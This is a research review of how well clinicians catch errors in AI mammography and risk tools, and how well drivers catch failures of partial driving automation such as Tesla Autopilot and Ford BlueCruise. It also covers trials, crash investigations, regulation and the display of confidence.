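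Early-stage residents chose the right next step for the patient in 77.3% of cases with sound estimates and 45.3% of cases with misleading ones. For advanced residents, who had all completed a rotation in breast radiology, the rate fell only from 90.7% to 89.3%. Their median confidence in the misleading estimates was 1 out of 5, compared with 3 among early-stage residents.

The advanced residents did far better than the very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment, most likely because the tasks differed. The residents read reports that already described the findings in words, while the radiologists had to find and interpret them on the images. The misleading estimates were also 33 to 80 percentage points away from the sound ones, which should look odd to anyone who can interpret the report. Ten residents per group are too few to show that a breast rotation protects people in general.

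A physician may also receive advice before she has formed her own view. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised simulation, a voice-based assistant made suggestions while physicians were still questioning the patient and forming hypotheses. The study also reported a sign of overreliance. When suggestions come this early, there is no unaided judgement to compare with the final one, so counting overturned judgements would not detect the influence of the suggestions.

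### Silent misses and false findings

Planted errors show how far clinicians will follow bad advice, but researchers choose where to plant them. A working system's errors may fall on cases that are also hard for people. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) used the real errors of a commercial AI tool. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with it. The researchers tracked their eyes both times. The mammograms included 14 with cancers that the AI had missed and 14 from healthy women that it had marked.

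| Clinicians | Error in the output | Correct without the error | Correct with the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening readers (Taib and colleagues) | Cancer left unmarked | 71% (no AI) | 39% |
| Screening readers (Taib and colleagues) | Healthy woman's image marked | 21% (no AI) | 39% |
| Early-stage residents (Dusunceli Atman and colleagues) | Risk too low for a malignant case | 92% (sound estimate) | 48% |
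| Early-stage residents (Dusunceli Atman and colleagues) | Risk too high for a benign case | 76% (sound estimate) | 48% |
| Advanced residents (Dusunceli Atman and colleagues) | Risk too low for a malignant case | 88% (sound estimate) | 96% |
| Advanced residents (Dusunceli Atman and colleagues) | Risk too high for a benign case | 92% (sound estimate) | 92% |

In the study by Taib and colleagues, screening readers were much worse at finding cancers the AI had missed when they read with the AI than when they read alone. This matches the 2004 study of older software by Alberdi and colleagues, which compared two different groups of readers. Taib and colleagues tested the same readers both ways, so a difference in skill between groups can't explain their result.

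More surprisingly, the readers did better on healthy women when the AI had wrongly marked the images. The tool scored its marks from 0 to 100 and displayed any that scored 10 or more, so readers may have taken a low score as a sign of low suspicion. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy woman's images with marks scoring 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on them without AI, and only two did with it.

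Another possible reason is that the readers became less willing to recall anyone. That would reduce both the cancers they found and the healthy women they recalled, and the 2004 study found the same combination. The eye tracking offers some support for this explanation. On cancers the AI had missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second with AI and 0.47 without it. A change that small probably can't explain the fall from 71% to 39% on its own, which suggests that many readers looked at much the same things but judged them differently. The AI session always came second, so a change in the readers' habits over the six weeks could also have contributed.

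According to AuntMinnie, the researchers concluded that vendors should prioritize reducing missed cancers, since readers may dismiss false marks. They added that this should not increase the number of marks, because readers took 34 seconds over cases with four or more marks and 25 seconds over cases with none. Lowering the threshold for showing a mark would catch more cancers but also add marks, so vendors would need a better model to achieve both aims.

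Less experienced clinicians seem prone to following wrong outputs, whether these are too low or too high. The early-stage residents chose the right next step in only 48% of malignant cases with a low estimate and 48% of benign cases with a high one. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, inexperienced radiologists were also more likely than their seniors to follow suggestions that were too high, with an average bias score of 4.0 compared with 1.2 for the most experienced. Hospitals that rely on trainees therefore cannot count on them to dismiss false alarms.

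A missing mark also differs from a low risk estimate in how a clinician can check it. She can compare the estimate with the report in front of her, as the advanced residents apparently did, but she has to search the whole image to discover that a mark is wrongly missing.

Experienced screening readers are a better safeguard against false marks than against missing ones, so an analyst could reasonably give them some credit for dismissing false marks. For cancers the AI misses, she should use the 39% rather than the 71%, and record the difference as an effect of the AI's output.

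### Plausible errors

Clinicians also miss more errors when the output comes with a reason to believe it. Chanda and colleagues asked physicians to judge whether each source the model cited supported its answer. When the model was wrong and the physician had first answered correctly, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 decisions if they thought no source supported the model, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did.

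Relying on the sources was usually sensible. The model was right on 92.9% of questions where at least one source supported its answer by majority vote, and on 65.8% of the others. Apparent support from the sources helped physicians correct their own mistakes, but it also led them to accept the few wrong answers that had such support.

The size of the effect is uncertain because Chanda and colleagues did not assign good or bad sources at random. Physicians who already found an answer convincing may have judged its sources more kindly, although they were told to assess the two separately. The wrong answers that appeared to be supported may also have been to harder questions. Still, the result fits Beck and colleagues' experiment, where online workers caught mistyped figures far more often than errors that took specialist knowledge to spot.

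Implausible errors may do less harm than their size suggests, because clinicians are more likely to notice them. If an AI system reports a 5% risk as 95%, an experienced clinician may well see the mistake, but a 20% risk reported as 10% could go unnoticed and change the clinician's decision. Engineers who rank errors by size alone would rate the first error as more serious.

### Evidence from hospitals and screening programmes

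Laboratory studies can't show whether these mistakes reach patients. Early field evidence from mammography was discouraging. In 2007, Fenton and colleagues published a large study of the detection software that preceded today's AI, as used in ordinary screening. They measured how well readers separated women with cancer from women without it, using the area under the curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Roy and colleagues quote the results as 0.871 with the software and 0.919 without it. The study did not randomly assign women or clinics to the two groups, so other differences between them may account for some of the gap.

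The best evidence on current software comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned women to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. Sánchez reviews its three published analyses. The latest covers *interval cancers*, which appear between screening rounds and include those that readers might have found if the AI had flagged them.

| Result in MASAI | With AI | Standard reading |
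|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of known cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. If using it had led to many more missed cancers, interval cancers should have risen. They fell slightly, although the uncertainty in the estimate does not rule out a rise of up to about 18%.

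The rise in sensitivity from 73.8% to 80.5% is harder to interpret. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer appeared later, so most of the improvement comes from additional cancers found at screening. Some of these may be dangerous cancers found early, and others may be overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have caused harm. The trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

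MASAI is good evidence for that programme's combination of AI and radiologists, but it doesn't measure how often radiologists catch the AI's errors. The trial could have succeeded even if radiologists did worse on every cancer the AI missed, provided the AI helped enough with the others. The arms also differed in how much human reading each mammogram received, so we can't infer from the result how a radiologist responds to a wrong output.

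*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial that compared notes by physicians who had the chatbot's help with notes by physicians who did not. A classifier could hardly tell the two sets apart, which the researchers took as evidence that physicians were not simply adopting the chatbot's content. The result suggests that physicians did not copy the chatbot wholesale, but it doesn't show that they caught its mistakes. The notes would also look alike if physicians had ignored the chatbot, or if it had mostly suggested what they would have written anyway.

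In colonoscopy, software marks possible growths on live video from inside the bowel. The usual measure of quality is the share of patients in whom the doctor finds an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer. The software raised this share from 40.4% to 54.8% in one randomised trial of 685 patients, and from 20.3% to 29.1% in another of 1,058. Neither trial measured cancers or deaths.

According to Sánchez, in a 2025 study doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of unassisted examinations before their clinics began using AI routinely and in 22.4% afterwards, a drop of about a fifth. If doctors lose skill by depending on the software, they will find fewer of the adenomas it misses and do worse whenever it is unavailable.

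Sánchez treats this as a signal from a single before-and-after study, not an established effect. The patients may have changed, or the doctors may have been busier. Analysts should still allow for the possibility that the effect is real, because they estimate the software's influence by comparing assisted clinicians with unaided ones. If unaided performance falls after a hospital adopts the software, a comparison with today's unaided clinicians will make the software look less harmful than it is.

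### From a 30% error rate to rare errors

In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 30% of the suggestions in the main set were wrong. Taib and colleagues' AI missed 14 of 40 cancers, or 35%. Researchers need error rates this high to observe enough mistakes, but a hospital would be unlikely to keep a system that was wrong so often.

Whether a tool helps overall depends heavily on how often the AI misses cancers. In Taib and colleagues' study, readers' detection rate fell 32 points on the cancers the AI missed. If the AI misses 35% of cancers, this lowers readers' overall detection rate by about 11 points, and the tool must raise detection of the other cancers by about 17 points to offset the loss. If the AI missed only 10% of cancers (an invented figure) and readers behaved the same way, the overall loss would be 3.2 points, and a gain of 3.6 points on the other cancers would offset it.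 The laboratory result and the MASAI result can therefore both be right.

Clinicians are not necessarily more likely to catch a wrong output when errors are rarer. A clinician who has seen 200 correct outputs in a row has good reason to check the next one less carefully. Students in Skitka's study followed most of their aid's wrong recommendations, even though these were rare. Radiologists in the study by Dratsch and colleagues saw wrong suggestions on nearly one image in three and mostly followed them, so frequent errors did not make them suspicious either, at least within a session.

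Real errors may also be harder to catch than planted ones, because researchers can put a wrong suggestion on an easy image, while a system in clinical use tends to fail on difficult ones. But clinicians in practice have the patient's history, colleagues and a reason to care. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that their participants may have been less diligent than at work because the images came without clinical background.

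Measuring the catch rate directly in a screening programme would take a very large study. MASAI's AI arm had about eight known cancers per 1,000 women. If the AI missed one cancer in ten, a study would have to screen 125,000 women to collect 100 missed cancers, which is more women than the trial enrolled. A programme that already uses AI could instead start with its interval cancers and check which were visible on the old images but not marked by the AI. It could then mix those images with ordinary ones and give them to readers who have no AI. The cancers that these readers find are the ones that the original readers might have caught without AI.

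## Do drivers catch the errors of driver-assistance systems?

Drivers have only seconds to correct a driver-assistance system's error, whereas a radiologist who doubts a piece of software can look at the image again. Cars with partial driving automation (Level 2) combine lane centring with adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows for traffic ahead. According to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the driver is responsible for everything else, including detecting hazards and failures of the automation.

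Drivers often get no signal that they need to act. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, distinguish silent failures, in which the system does not work as intended, from limitations that the maker has declared, often in the car's manual. For example, a system may be unable to recognise an object lying in the lane. Both seem the same to the driver, because the car keeps driving as before.

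### The time a driver has

To prevent a crash, the driver has to notice the hazard, understand that the car will not deal with it, and act. If she is travelling at 120 km/h (about 33 metres a second) towards a stationary car and brakes at 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road, she needs about 79 metres to stop (the square of her speed divided by twice the deceleration). At 120 km/h the car covers that distance in 2.4 seconds, so she has to start braking at least that long before she would hit the other car.

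If the stationary car comes into view five seconds ahead, she has 2.6 seconds for everything else. The times below are invented.

| What the driver does | Time before she brakes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Notices (1 s), understands (1 s), moves her foot (0.5 s) | 2.5 s | Stops 4 metres short |
| The same, but first waits a second to see whether the car will brake | 3.5 s | Hits at about 73 km/h |
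| The same as the first driver, but was looking at a map for the first two seconds | 4.5 s | Hits at about 107 km/h |

The second driver's delay is specific to automation. A driver supervising a car that has braked by itself all morning has a reason to wait for it to brake again, whereas someone driving by hand knows she must brake herself. A one-second delay can turn a safe stop into a serious crash.

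A driver who takes over from the system may be able to steer around an obstacle in less distance than she needs to stop, if the next lane is free. But drivers steer less steadily just after they take over. In an experiment by Navarro and colleagues, drivers who resumed control to avoid an obstacle swung further sideways and came closer to a collision than drivers who had been steering all along. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, which describes the experiment, attributes such effects to a broken link between gaze and hands, since where drivers look no longer guides the steering when software does it.

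### Drivers who watched the obstacle and hit it

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, used three test-track experiments with 106 drivers to study how drivers respond to a hazard after supervising automation that has worked well. In two of the experiments, 76 drivers faced an obstacle that the car would not avoid by itself. Pipkorn and colleagues later analysed the same 76 drivers in more detail.

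The car was a Volvo, and a safety driver in the back seat simulated the automation. The researchers told participants that the system had limits, gave objects in the lane as an example, and asked them to intervene whenever necessary. A test leader triggered a dashboard warning if a participant looked away for too long or too often. Thirty of the 76 participants also had to keep their hands on the wheel.

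Each participant followed another car for 30 minutes at up to 70 km/h. The car in front then swerved out of the lane, revealing either a rubbish bag or a balloon made to look like a stationary car, about 60 metres (three seconds) ahead. The participants' car neither braked nor warned them. Stopping from 70 km/h takes about 27 metres of hard braking, so they had roughly 1.7 seconds before they had to start braking.

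Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the obstacle while looking at it. The warnings had kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, as intended. According to Pipkorn and colleagues, drivers who had to hold the wheel responded no earlier than the others. Afterwards, 95% of those who crashed said they had expected the automation to act. Most of them (77%) had not realised they needed to act or had realised it too late.

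All the drivers who crashed reported high trust in the automation's ability to handle the situation. But the researchers asked about trust after the event, and drivers who have just crashed may overstate how much they had trusted the system. Attention also played some part. In the half-hour before the obstacle appeared, 70% of those who crashed had looked at the road ahead unusually little, so some of them may have been less aware of the traffic when the car in front swerved.

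The 72% catch rate is uncertain because only 76 drivers took part, and the 95% confidence interval for the share who crashed runs from about 19% to 39%. A test track also removes much of the danger, and a driver may decide that a rubbish bag isn't worth swerving for, though about as many drivers hit the balloon car as hit the bag. All 76 used the automation, so the study doesn't show how many would have crashed when driving by hand. Even so, 72% is far below the 90% an analyst would need to rate the event "normally controllable", and these drivers got better instructions than most car buyers do.

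### Attention after hours and weeks

In *Do you trust me?*, participants spent a couple of hours in a car on public roads while an experimenter in the back seat simulated the automation. When the car later swerved to avoid a sudden hazard, most of them did not intervene. The researchers infer that participants trusted the system, although they did not measure trust with a questionnaire. Not intervening was also reasonable, because the car was already avoiding the hazard. But doing nothing would be a mistake if the car failed to react, and a driver has about a second to tell whether it will.

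Drivers seem to pay less attention the longer they use these systems. In 2020, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, reported on a trial with MIT in which 20 volunteers each drove one of two cars for a month. Those whose car had lane centring were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel, at the end of the month as at the beginning. Twenty drivers are too few to give a reliable rate for drivers in general, and disengagement does not always lead to a crash. But more disengagement would mean that drivers catch fewer errors, and a half-hour experiment would miss this change.

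### Hazards that were visible before Autopilot crashes

In an early fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, a Model S drove into the side of a lorry crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, in May 2016, killing the car's driver. The NTSB found that in 37 minutes with Autopilot on, the car detected his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, reviewed 956 crashes between 2018 and August 2023 in which Tesla's Autopilot was initially alleged to have been in use (*Additional Information Regarding EA22002*, 2024). It set many of these aside, including 165 that were another vehicle's fault and 131 with too little information. In 211 of the remaining crashes, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, person or object in its path. These crashes killed 14 people.

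For 109 of the frontal crashes, the investigators determined how long before impact an attentive driver could have seen the hazard.

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Under 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In more than half of these crashes, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds, long enough for the first driver in the worked example to stop. But among 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before the crash or not at all in 82%, and steered equally late or not at all in 78%.

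The table can't give a catch rate because it contains only crashes. It leaves out drivers who saw a stopped lorry ahead and braked, and there may be thousands of them for every driver who crashed. It does show that lack of time explains only a minority of the crashes. The drivers who crashed had also met Tesla's requirements for staying engaged, so a driver could satisfy the car's monitoring without being ready to act.

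NHTSA also examined 16 collisions with emergency and road-maintenance vehicles, in which the car's warnings usually came too late to help. Where video was available, the scene would have been visible for about eight seconds on average before impact. In most of the collisions, the warning sounded immediately before impact, and automatic emergency braking intervened in about half. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than one second before impact. At 120 km/h, a car travels 33 metres in one second, but needs about 79 metres to brake to a stop.

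NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other makers' Level 2 systems and called Tesla an outlier because it combined weak checks on driver engagement with few restrictions on where and how drivers could use the system. Autopilot resisted the driver's steering and switched its own steering off if the driver turned the wheel hard enough. Other systems that the agency tested let the driver steer and then resumed on their own. Drivers who can make small corrections without switching off the automatic steering have a reason to stay involved, whereas Tesla's design made them choose between leaving the car alone and taking over.

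In December 2023, after discussions with NHTSA, Tesla recalled every model that it had equipped with Autopilot. It acknowledged that Autopilot's controls might be insufficient, in certain circumstances, for a system that requires constant human supervision. The remedy was a software update that added controls and alerts. In April 2024 NHTSA closed its investigation and opened another into whether the remedy worked, citing crashes after the update and the results of its own preliminary tests. Tesla had also said that part of the remedy required owners to opt in and that drivers could easily reverse it.

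Some Autopilot crashes in the analysis closely resemble the one in Williston. In July 2023, seven years after the Williston crash, a Model Y in Warrenton, Virginia, struck the side of a lorry turning across a highway. The investigators concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the lorry in time to avoid it.

### Two stationary cars and Ford's BlueCruise

Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped highways. A camera on the steering column tracks where the driver is looking, and the system alerts her if she looks away from the road for five seconds.

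On 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise hit a stationary Honda in the centre lane of a highway in San Antonio, Texas, at 74.7 mph (120 km/h). The Honda's driver died. A car ahead of the Ford had just changed lanes to avoid the Honda. Neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered.

The Ford's driver-monitoring system alerted its driver 29 and eight seconds before the crash, and he looked up briefly each time. In the last five seconds, according to the car's records, he looked at the road three times, for at most 0.4 seconds in total. He spent most of the rest looking at the central screen, which displayed directions to a charging station. The system still classed him as attentive because any glance at the road of 0.2 seconds or more reset its five-second timer. A driver could therefore look at a screen nearly all the time without triggering an alert, as long as he looked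 up every few seconds.

The NTSB attributed the crash to the driver's distraction and overreliance on the automation, and named the failure of the car's systems to detect and respond to the Honda as a contributing factor. Ford had designed its cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph. Its automatic emergency braking could still respond to them, but only when the camera and radar together gave it high confidence, which Ford did not expect in such conditions. The owner's manual did not mention the 65 mph limit, so a driver who had read it could still have expected the car to slow down.

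Ford chose this limit to reduce false braking, even though it meant missing stationary vehicles. At long range, the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and a car that brakes hard for a bridge endangers the traffic behind it.

The second crash happened on 3 March 2024 in Philadelphia. A Mach-E travelling at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone hit two stationary cars and killed two people. Its driver was impaired by alcohol and probably using her phone, and the monitoring system could not tell whether a driver was looking at the road or at a phone held in front of them. BlueCruise let her drive hands-free at 27 mph over the limit, and drivers could leave off Ford's system for keeping the car to the speed limit.

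A sober driver at 45 mph might have avoided this crash, so it is weaker evidence about ordinary supervision than the San Antonio crash. But drunk and distracted people drive these cars too. Ford noted that the NTSB had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to a CNN story carried by KTVZ. But a function that works as designed can still be inadequate for its task, which is the kind of hazard ISO 21448 covers. The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said the crashes would still have happened with Ford's updated version of BlueCruise, as Shepardson reported for Reuters.

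### Do cars with partial automation crash less?

Drivers could miss many of a system's errors and still be safer with it if it prevents enough of their own. In 2024, two insurer-funded organisations, the IIHS and the Highway Loss Data Institute, compared BMW and Nissan cars with and without partial automation. They found little evidence that partial automation prevented crashes beyond those already prevented by features such as automatic emergency braking, which works whether the driver or the system is steering.

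Comparisons of this kind can easily miss an effect, because insurance records generally don't include whether the system was on during a crash. If drivers used it for 10% of their mileage and it halved their crashes over those miles (both figures invented), their total crashes would fall by only 5%, which is hard to distinguish from chance or from differences between buyers. The insurers' results are evidence against a large benefit, but they don't rule out a small benefit or a small harm.

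Tesla publishes much more favourable figures. It usually reports the miles driven per crash that sets off an airbag or another explosive safety device, with and without Autopilot. The main problem with this comparison is that people use driver assistance mostly on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than other roads. Suppose that cars crash 0.2 times per million miles on motorways and once per million miles elsewhere, whether or not the system is on. If drivers use it only on motorways and do 80% of their manual driving elsewhere, manual driving will average 0.84 crashes per million miles. The system will look about four times as safe even though it prevented no crashes.

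Counting crashes is also difficult. According to NHTSA, Tesla receives data mostly on crashes that set off a device such as an airbag, and only 18% of the crashes that US police reported in 2021 involved an airbag deployment. Comparing a maker's airbag crashes with all police-reported crashes would therefore make its cars look more than five times as safe as they are. A car also can't send a report if the crash destroys its antenna or if it has no mobile signal, and the agency found Autopilot crashes that the cars had not reported to Tesla.

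Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an online forum. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when NTSB investigators called. A manufacturer that can miss a fatal crash for a month probably undercounts minor ones by a wide margin. The NTSB has recommended that new cars with partial automation record what the system was doing in a crash and automatically notify the maker. Until they do, makers and insurers can't say with much confidence whether drivers are safer with the system on.

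### Rules for monitoring the driver

Regulators have concentrated on keeping the driver attentive. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which came into force on 22 September 2024, sets conditions for approving what it calls driver control assistance systems in the countries that apply it. The systems must monitor the driver and warn her when she disengages. The United States doesn't take part in the agreement behind the regulation.

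GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) summarises an April 2026 proposal to change the regulation, which would let cars start manoeuvres by themselves away from highways and would cover periods in which the system does not ask for hands on the wheel. In exchange, makers would have to monitor drivers more closely, meet controllability requirements in complex situations and report on how their systems perform in use. A UN working group sent the proposal to a vote in June 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Norway's representative welcomed the stricter monitoring but worried that the rest would bring these systems too close to self-driving ones. Another proposal would let systems operate without asking for hands on the wheel on highway-like roads at up to 130 km/h.

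Removing the hands-on requirement may reduce safety less than expected, since drivers in the Volvo experiment responded no sooner when they had to hold the wheel. But a system that monitors gaze instead needs to do so better than BlueCruise did in 2024. The NTSB has asked Ford to detect short distractions that add up over time and to distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone in front of it. Most of the drivers who crashed on the test track did so because they expected the car to brake, which even a better camera can't detect.

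In 2026 the UN's World Forum adopted a separate regulation on systems that detect drowsiness and warn the driver, by 35 votes to none, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Driver Drowsiness and Attention Warning (DDAW) System* (2026). The camera in the Mach-E checked only for distraction. Ford has another feature that infers drowsiness from the way a person steers, so it stops working when the driver hands the steering to the car.

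The United States has no equivalent requirement for monitoring drivers. In March 2026 the NTSB, which can recommend changes but not order them, asked NHTSA to require monitoring that minimises disengagement and misuse in all new cars with partial automation. It noted that the IIHS and the European New Car Assessment Programme, which rate cars for buyers, already run stricter tests. NTSB board member Thomas Chapman accused NHTSA of a "lack of leadership", according to Shepardson. WardsAuto reports that NHTSA has opened its own investigation of BlueCruise. A recent federal safety standard for collision avoidance covers stationary vehicles at night.

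### Which errors drivers catch

Sudden braking with nothing ahead is one of the errors that drivers notice at once. They can easily correct it by pressing the accelerator, so the danger is mostly to people in vehicles following too closely. NHTSA investigated complaints of Teslas that slowed abruptly at higher speeds for no visible reason, then closed the case, citing "a low demonstrated hazard to drivers". It added that this was not a finding that no defect existed.

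When a car fails to brake for a stationary vehicle, the driver feels no change and has to notice that braking should have started by now. Ford's 65 mph limit therefore replaced an error that drivers catch with one they often miss. The limit may still be the right choice, because a car passes far more signs and bridges than stopped cars, so even a low rate of false braking would often startle drivers. But a designer who compares the two errors only by how often the software makes them would underestimate the harm from missed vehicles.

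A third kind of error occurs when the steering switches off without the driver noticing. In 55 of the crashes that NHTSA analysed in detail, the driver appeared to have turned off Autopilot's steering by accident while the cruise control stayed on. The car kept its speed, so little seemed to change until it drifted out of its lane. In 43 of these crashes, the impact came less than five seconds after the steering went off. Part of the cause was the car's check that the driver's hands were on the wheel. A user interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* said it was hard to turn the wheel enough to pass this check without accidentally switching Autopilot off. In *Group trust dynamics during a risky driving experience in a Tesla*, a driver who was asked to turn Autopilot back on replied that they thought it was on.

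It is harder to assess whether drivers catch a slow drift while the steering assistance is still on. The Mountain View crash is a clear case of such a drift, but its driver was probably distracted, and attentive drivers may routinely correct these drifts without anyone recording it. The crash is evidence that a gentle wrong turn does not reliably make a distracted driver look back at the road.

| Error | What the driver perceives | What the evidence suggests |
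|---|---|---|
| Brakes for nothing | Strong deceleration | Usually caught; NHTSA cited a low demonstrated hazard |
| Does not brake for a stationary object | No change | 28% hit it on a test track (Victor and colleagues) |
| Steering switches off, cruise stays on | A gradual drift at constant speed | Often missed; 55 crashes in NHTSA's detailed analysis |
| Loses grip on a wet road | The car leaves its lane almost immediately | Noticed, but often too late to correct; 53 crashes in the same analysis |

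Drivers cannot always correct an obvious error. On slippery roads (last row), the car left its lane almost as soon as it lost grip, and even an alert driver may not have had time to recover. An error is easy to catch only if the driver notices it early, understands it and can still do something about it.

Predictable errors are easier to catch. DeGuzman (2019), in *Driver Gaze Behaviour*, trained 16 drivers to identify situations in which the automation would fail. They changed where they looked as a predictable failure approached, and they put their hands on the wheel and took over sooner than they did when a failure was unpredictable. The drivers in the Volvo experiment had also received a warning about objects in the lane, but they could not know when one would appear. Drivers can prepare for a stretch of road where the markings end more easily than for an object that could appear at any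 moment and almost never does.

Rare errors are the hardest for drivers to catch. If a driver met a stationary car in her lane once a year, and her car braked by itself for 95 out of 100 of them, she would wait 20 years on average to see it fail. Until then, she would learn from experience that the car brakes by itself.

Like mammogram readers, drivers may also become less attentive as the software improves, so a better system can make car and driver together perform worse for a while. Suppose that the car fails to brake for ten of every 100 stationary vehicles, and that drivers catch 72% of these failures, as they did on the test track. They then hit 2.8 vehicles. If engineers halve the failures to five but drivers come to expect the car to brake and catch only 30%, they hit 3.5. If engineers cut the failures to one, drivers hit at most one vehicle even if they catch none. All these figures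 except the 72% are invented, and nobody has measured how fast the catch rate falls as systems improve. A maker would have to measure it with drivers who have used the car for months, because new users have not yet learned to rely on the system.

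## Does showing confidence help the operator?

Breast cancer is so rare in screening that most of the women whom detection software marks are healthy. Suppose that 0.6% of the women in a programme have cancer, and that the software marks 90% of the cancers (its *sensitivity*) and leaves 93% of healthy women unmarked (its *specificity*). For 100,000 women, this gives:

| | Women with cancer | Healthy women | Share with cancer |
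|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | 540 | 6,958 | 7.2% |
| Unmarked | 60 | 92,442 | 0.065% |
| All | 600 | 99,400 | 0.6% |

A woman whose case is unmarked has about a one in 1,540 risk of cancer, roughly a ninth of the average. At 60 cases an hour, a reader would come across a cancer about every 14 minutes among the marked cases and every 26 hours among the unmarked ones. It is reasonable for a reader who is short of time to look less carefully at unmarked cases.

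Her misses will then be concentrated in the unmarked cases. Suppose she recalls 90% of the women with marked cancers (an invented figure) but only 39% of those with unmarked ones, the rate Taib and colleagues measured when readers had the AI's output. She would miss 54 marked cancers and 37 unmarked ones, so the unmarked cases would contain a tenth of the cancers but four in ten of her misses. If she recalled 71% of the women with unmarked cancers, as the same readers did without the AI, she would miss only 17 of those cancers.

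In clinical practice, radiologists accept negative outputs more readily than positive ones. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) tracked nearly 400 radiologists who used software to look for blood clots in the lungs on more than 100,000 scans. The radiologists agreed with 84% of the software's positive findings and 97% of its negative ones. These rates don't show whether the radiologists or the software were correct, and follow-up scans don't settle it. When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot and the software had not, both found no clot on 54% of follow-up scans within 30 days. The radiologist may have been wrong the first time, or treatment may have dissolved the clot.

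People also find it hard to calculate how likely a disease is from a software result. In *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?* (2022), researchers told 28 radiologists how common cancer was, how often the software marked women with and without it, and whether it had marked a particular woman. The radiologists then estimated her chance of having cancer without seeing her mammogram. Their estimates were 30 percentage points too high on average, and those of 25 lay people were 37 points too high.

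The radiologists' estimates barely changed with how common the disease was, although prevalence makes a large difference. If software marks every woman with cancer and 5% of healthy women, a marked woman has a 9% chance of cancer when 5 women in 1,000 have it, and a 51% chance when 50 in 1,000 do.

The task was artificial, since readers at work look at images, and some of the imaginary software marked 95% of healthy women. The radiologists also overestimated the risk of unmarked cases. That should make a reader search those cases more carefully, but when screening readers use software, they find fewer of the cancers it leaves unmarked than they would without it. Readers' estimates of risk may have little to do with how they search. The researchers suggest that software could state each woman's probability of cancer, so that the reader would not have to calculate it. If the probabilities were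 right, the reader could also use them to see which unmarked cases deserve a longer look.

### Why calibrated software still makes confident errors

*Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches how often the output is right. If software displays "90%" on 1,000 cases and is right on 900 of them, it is well calibrated at that level. It is still wrong on the other 100, and the operator sees the same "90%" on those as on the 900 it got right.

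Those 100 errors may be concentrated in one kind of case. Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 cases are easy and the software is right on 760 of them (95%), while 200 are difficult and it is right on 140 (70%). The average is 90%, but an operator with a difficult case faces a 30% chance of error, three times the 10% implied by the display. In the example from Strigini and colleagues, readers' results also depended most on the software in difficult cases, so overconfidence there would do the most harm.

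Good calibration alone doesn't make a number useful. Software that gave every woman in the programme a 0.6% risk would be perfectly calibrated, but it wouldn't help the reader decide whom to recall. The reader needs confidence that is higher when the software is right than when it is wrong, a property that *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) calls *metacognitive sensitivity*.

Many systems are poorly calibrated even on average. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people who answered questions with AI help, cites a finding by Guo and colleagues (2017) that modern neural networks are often wrong when their confidence is high and right when it is low.

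### Scores that changed only the reader's confidence

In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten radiology residents read 112 mammography examinations. Four weeks later they read them again with software that marked suspicious areas and rated each breast as having no findings or low, medium or high suspicion. The second time, they also saw their first answers. They judged each breast separately, which gave 2,230 pairs of readings.

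The residents changed their BI-RADS category in 9.7% of readings. In another 14.6% they kept the category and changed only their confidence in it, and for 83.4% of those changes they said they trusted the AI over their first judgement. The share of readings in which they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 rose from 70.0% to 81.3%, but their exact agreement with two expert radiologists rose only from 46.6% to 47.6%.

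The software did help somewhat. Of the breasts that the experts considered suspicious enough for a biopsy to be an option, the residents agreed on 82.3% with the software, up from 72.0%, with no increase in false alarms. But the study used the experts' opinion as its standard, so it can't show whether the residents found more cancers.

No group reread the images without the AI, so some of the extra confidence may have come from seeing them a second time. If the AI caused the increase, looking only at changed decisions would miss an effect that could matter later, because a resident who feels sure of a wrong reading is probably less likely to ask a senior colleague to check it.

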